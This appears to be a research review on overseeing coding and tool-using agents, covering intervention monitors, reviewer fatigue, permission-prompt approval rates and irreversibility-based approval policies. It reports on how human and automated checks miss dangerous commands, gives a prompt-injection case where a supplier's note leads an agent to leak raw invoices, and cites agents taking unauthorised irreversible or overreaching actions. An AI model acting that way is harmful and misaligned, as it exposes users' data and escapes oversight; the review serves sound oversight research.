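### A monitor that gives directions

Auto mode and Auto-review are meant to stop dangerous actions. Other monitors are meant to stop an agent from failing at its task, which is harder to judge because a bad edit often looks much like a good one. HiSentinel, described in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), checks each action before it runs. The paper cites a study of 1,184 failed command-line runs. In half of these runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and was beyond recovery around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

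HiSentinel can allow an action, block it and suggest a correction, or pause to ask a human for missing information. In one case, an agent was supposed to suppress certain warnings in a documentation program. It proposed a new branch of code that did nothing, so the program would still have issued the warnings. HiSentinel blocked the edit and asked for a correction. The agent then moved its check ahead of the warning code, and the tests passed.

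HiSentinel is a small language model that learned from a larger one with the benefit of hindsight. A language model first labelled thousands of decision points from recorded runs, and human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the proposed interventions as unnecessary or badly timed. A large "teacher" model then learned to judge whether to intervene from the proposed action and the record of what happened next. HiSentinel, the "student", doesn't have that record. Apart from a scaling constant, its training minimises

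$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda\, m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the task, the history and the proposed action, $y$ is the correct label, and $f$ is the record of what happened afterwards. The first term trains the student to predict the label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, moves the student's probability of intervening towards the teacher's. The value of $m$ is 1 if the teacher is right and access to $f$ made it more confident of the right answer, and 0 otherwise. This keeps the student from copying the teacher when $f$ didn't help.

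An agent solved 15 of 50 software tasks alone and 22 with HiSentinel, including eight it had failed alone, but it failed one it had previously solved. HiSentinel intervened 242 times. Zhao and colleagues judged that 109 of these interventions helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm. They judged the interventions without looking at what happened afterwards, so "helped" here means that an intervention was sensible given what was known at the time.

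Another method, SWE-PRM, gave advice every five steps using the same small model as HiSentinel, but without HiSentinel's training. Only three of its 284 interventions helped. It rescued one task and spoiled six.

| | Would-be failures rescued | Would-be successes spoiled | Failure rate needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HiSentinel | 8 of 35 (23%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 23% |
| SWE-PRM | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |

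The agent failed 70% of the time on its own, so it did better with HiSentinel and worse with SWE-PRM, even though the two intervened about equally often.

The size of HiSentinel's gain is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues tried reusing some of the monitor's earlier computations to save time, which should have barely affected its decisions. But tiny numerical differences changed a few of them, and the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. The result on 50 tasks can therefore shift by four for reasons unrelated to the monitor's quality. Reassuringly, HiSentinel also helped two other agents. One went from 10 solved tasks to 15, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 30 to 33.

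Missing bad actions seemed to do more harm than raising false alarms. Two versions of HiSentinel with different training raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the actions they should have stopped, and agents using them solved only 17 and 18 tasks. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can sometimes recognise a harmless false alarm and carry on, but nothing stops a bad action that the monitor misses.

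### Acting on 93% or 23% of opportunities

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SURE-Act, which chooses what kind of step an agent must take next: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. Liu and colleagues tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use software tools to complete users' requests.

The training data came from a method that is rarely possible outside a simulator. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment, tried every permitted kind of step in a separate copy, and let the agent finish the task each time. They scored each of the 3,115 outcomes as

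$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r,$$

where $s$ is success, $c$ is the cost of the interaction, and $r$ is 1 if the agent took an irreversible action without the required authorisation and 0 otherwise. Both weights, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, were 1. SURE-Act learned to predict these outcomes and pick the step with the best predicted score.

When SURE-Act kept control for the whole task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the average score by 7.1 points out of 100. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once SURE-Act has proposed the same kind of step three times in a row. With this rule, it overrode the agent at 23% of decision points and raised the average score by 3.4 points.

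A likely reason is distribution shift. Each training example shows what happens when the overseer overrides the agent once and then lets it act freely. Repeated overrides lead to situations that these examples don't cover.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of repeated proposals needed to return control. The new tasks in the table come from families that were not used in development.

| Repeats before control returns | Override rate, development tasks | Change in score | Override rate, new tasks | Change in score |
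|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9% | +3.8 | 10% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 19% | +3.6 | 20% | +2.3 |
| 4 | 31% | +3.5 | 32% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 44% | +1.2 | 42% | −0.7 |

Across nine decision rules, the correlation between override rate and score was −0.77. This does not establish that frequent overrides cause low scores, because the rules also differed in which steps they overrode. A monitor with poor judgement may both override more often and choose worse steps to override, so its score would be low even if frequency itself did no harm. HiSentinel and SWE-PRM intervened at similar rates with opposite results, which shows how much the choice of steps can matter.

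The table is better evidence because the same monitor chooses the steps in every row. But allowing more repeats also lets the monitor keep control until later in the task, so the overrides differ in timing as well as number. To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers could cancel a random share of one monitor's overrides and see how the score changes.

Liu and colleagues also compared SURE-Act with a schedule that overrode the agent about equally often but always with the same kind of step. SURE-Act scored 2.0 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.4. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether SURE-Act's choice of steps added anything to the benefit of stopping early.

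The training labels were also unstable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the step labelled best changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The gain of 3.4 points is also uncertain for unfamiliar work, because its interval included zero when they treated each family of related tasks as one unit.

SURE-Act made agents more successful but not safer. On the development tasks, the version with the stopping rule raised the rate of critical errors by 2.2 percentage points. These errors are the unauthorised irreversible actions that $r$ was meant to discourage. With every rule that lowered the score, the agent made fewer critical errors than it did alone.

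## How often can people be asked before their oversight gets worse?

A person who approves an agent's actions has to find a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1940s. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

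People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, an artificial version of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. Harmful commands from a working agent are probably rarer than 1 in 100.

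Frequent false alarms may slow people down, but the evidence is mixed. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the monitor alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours, although a busy shift could cause both the extra alarms and the delay. Wickens and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect in about 500 collision warnings at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond and no more likely to ignore them. One likely reason is that controllers are already watching the aircraft and can quickly tell whether a warning is real. A programmer who looks up from other work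 to read a single line of code has much less context for judging it.

### What people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 1 command in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more telling. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous.

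Many users have arranged to be asked less. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such choices to trouble. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, often to avoid hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it can authorise any code inside the script.

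People who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

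Code reviewers may become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the least experienced tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the most experienced tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents may have improved, leaving reviewers fewer faults to comment on. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't separate fatigue from justified trust.

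### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers avoids that problem because the researchers knew the right answer. The testers were professionals doing coding work in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. They also gave the same commands to the monitor in auto mode. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

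| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the monitor stopped 89%. If either one could block a command, they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. They were a poor backstop for the monitor because they caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

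The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Those who got that far may have been faster or less careful from the start.

Even the early testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for all testers, so fatigue within the session explains little of the gap between people and the monitor. The test environment may explain more. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they had no code or data of their own to lose. They might refuse far more dangerous commands on a company's live database. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for people or the monitor, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored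 100%.

Anthropic's comparison uses real sessions with real stakes, but differences in users and tasks aren't its only weakness. Its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, with invented counts, that manual approval and auto mode each produced 24 seriously harmful sessions, and the system flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as the reported figures, even though the amount of harm was equal. The comparison is some evidence in favour of auto mode, but we can't tell from it how much harm auto mode prevents.

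### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who stop approving each action haven't necessarily stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

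Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and users who disliked the agent may have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is a good way to correct an agent that has misunderstood the task, but a person can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

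The agent can also reduce the burden by choosing when to ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

### A reviewer who gets tired

If each request makes a reviewer less careful, asking about everything could let more harm through than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a simple model. The probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after handling $\ell$ requests is

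$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and catches only 20% from 65 onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised. A language model gave most of the unclear ones a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more of the dangerous actions to the reviewer, but the reviewer is more tired when those actions arrive.

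| Requests before tiring ($C$) | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds. The same assumption implies that a large number of routine requests can tire a reviewer before a harmful one arrives.

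But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the model shows only what would follow if people tired in this way. No person reviewed the actions in the simulation. To see how much reviewers might disagree about risk, Turan had three language-model personas label the actions. They agreed only moderately, with one labelling 87 actions safe and another only 45. Turan scored the results against one person's labels.

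The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the set of actions and on the reviewer getting no rest. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's labels, far more than in ordinary work. If the same actions arrived in five batches of 25, and a reviewer with $C = 25$ recovered fully between batches, escalating everything would catch every dangerous action.

Anthropic's testers suggest that the model overestimates people. The model's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while the testers started at about 17%.

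Fatigue can still be added to the cost rule from earlier. Suppose a reviewer is on the sloping part of the curve and will handle 40 more requests, each with a 2% risk of a failure that causes a loss of 50. If one extra request now lowers the chance of catching each later failure by 2 percentage points, it adds an expected loss of $40 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 0.8$. A false alarm that would otherwise cause a loss of 1 then causes a loss of 1.8. For a fresh reviewer with only a few requests ahead, an extra request would add almost nothing.

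In another simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the best policy for asking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. Asking less often helped only if the remaining requests were the important ones.

### Being asked too rarely

Neither simulation includes the risk that a person who is almost never asked will lose the ability to answer well. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this for people who hand over their own work. Skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, grows with practice and fades without it. If a person always delegates a fraction $p$ of the work, skill settles at

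$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p},$$

where $\Delta$ sets how strongly skill fades without practice. With $\Delta = 2$, a person who delegates 10% of the work ends up with a skill of 0.82. Delegating half leads to 0.33, and delegating 90% to 0.05.

People tend to delegate more when the AI does better than they do. When the model includes this tendency, it has two stable outcomes: people keep practising and become highly skilled, or they delegate everything and lose their skill. A small difference in starting skill can decide which one happens. A more capable AI makes the loss of skill more likely, but it also prolongs the short-term benefits.

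Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit the model to measurements of people, and reviewing a command is different from writing one. Even so, someone who no longer writes database commands may lose the ability to recognise a destructive one. Approving 200 harmless prompts a day probably wouldn't preserve that ability. Doing some of the work by hand, or practising on realistic failures, seems more likely to preserve it.

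### Approving a plan

An agent can ask once about its plan instead of asking about every step. The industry already has several such tools, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a move towards combining them according to the length and stakes of the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and previews of file edits give users the most information, while prompts to approve a single command, which are far more common, often show only one line of code.

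The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but none of these studies tests whether people catch more harm by reviewing plans than by reviewing commands. A randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports that 50 professional analysts working with a coding agent chose, 86% of the time, the option it had been randomly assigned to favour. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that a person who formally makes a decision may still leave it to the agent.

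Reviewing a plan also can't catch what goes wrong later. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into the report. The original plan was fine, and the final request to send the auditor a report looks fine too.

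Further checks during the task might catch this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming once at the end. That preference doesn't show that people make better decisions that way.

### Showing the consequences

A more informative prompt can help people make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

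| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the summary explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary improved results by a further 8 percentage points or so, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening, so the summary may not have helped.

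The study lasted about 20 minutes, too short to tell whether people would keep reading the summaries after a week. Harmful requests were also far more common than in real work, which should have made them easier to notice. The better prompts also take longer to answer. Answering 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the plain prompt and about 1 hour 50 minutes with the summary. People under time pressure would probably start skimming, so detailed prompts make most sense when people receive few of them.

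The summary must also be correct. In a separate test without people, the monitor that supplies the summary's facts detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the summary would get no warning of the other 11%.

### Rules set in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide once for each kind of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it had been asked to do. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a model passed on to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

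| | Asked about every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, a person had explicitly approved 133.

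The group with 18 prompts blocked the most, which counts against the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful answers. But they had only a couple of minutes of decisions to make, so the study is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. Some of the overreach was harmless or even welcome. In every group, more than 80% of people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. The comparison also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group.

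A program can also infer a rule from repeated approvals, much as a "don't ask again" button invites users to set one. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against this inference because someone who approves the same thing ten times may be tired of the question rather than happy with the action.

### Asking only about what can't be undone

If a person's attention is limited, it seems best used on irreversible actions, and users appear to agree. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent and found that high stakes alone didn't make them want confirmation. They seemed to want it when an action was irreversible or visible to others, although the tasks differed in too many ways to be sure.

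If agents asked only before irreversible actions, the number of prompts saved would depend on what counts as irreversible. In its February study, Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its technology, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. Asking about those alone would mean 1 request in 125 actions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses a more cautious standard. Its system asks about any action that can't be undone exactly and treats unfamiliar actions as irreversible. It also asks before an agent that has read data contacts an outside destination, because a leak can't be undone.

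Researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs and counted how often each policy would have asked for approval. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of the runs with successful attacks.

| When the system asks | Harmful actions it would have asked about | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| For anything that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
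| For actions that are hard to undo | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

Their policy covered 11 more attacks, all because it treated web visits as possible leaks, but it didn't reduce the number of requests. No people took part, so the replay can't show whether anyone would have refused the harmful actions.

It can also be hard to tell what is reversible. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI, only half of the ratings matched those in the researchers' own registry. In other experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased changes that a colleague had made since. Where a backup allows a full restoration, though, the agent doesn't need to ask, which is safer than relying on a tired person to give the right answer.

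### Is there a safe number of requests?

None of this evidence supports a universal limit. The tester study comes closest because it found a drop after 50 prompts, but its testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. Turan's best escalation rate depends on the reviewer's assumed capacity and on how many actions arrive at once. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests with the most informative prompt as with the plainest, even though they all judged the same number of requests. A limit based only on the number of requests would therefore be too strict for some reviewers and too loose for others.

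An organisation could measure its own limit by randomly varying how many routine requests people handle before they see a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. With one imitation per person, it would need about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5%. A smaller team could show each person several imitations, but dangerous commands would then seem more common than in real work, so people would probably watch for them more carefully.
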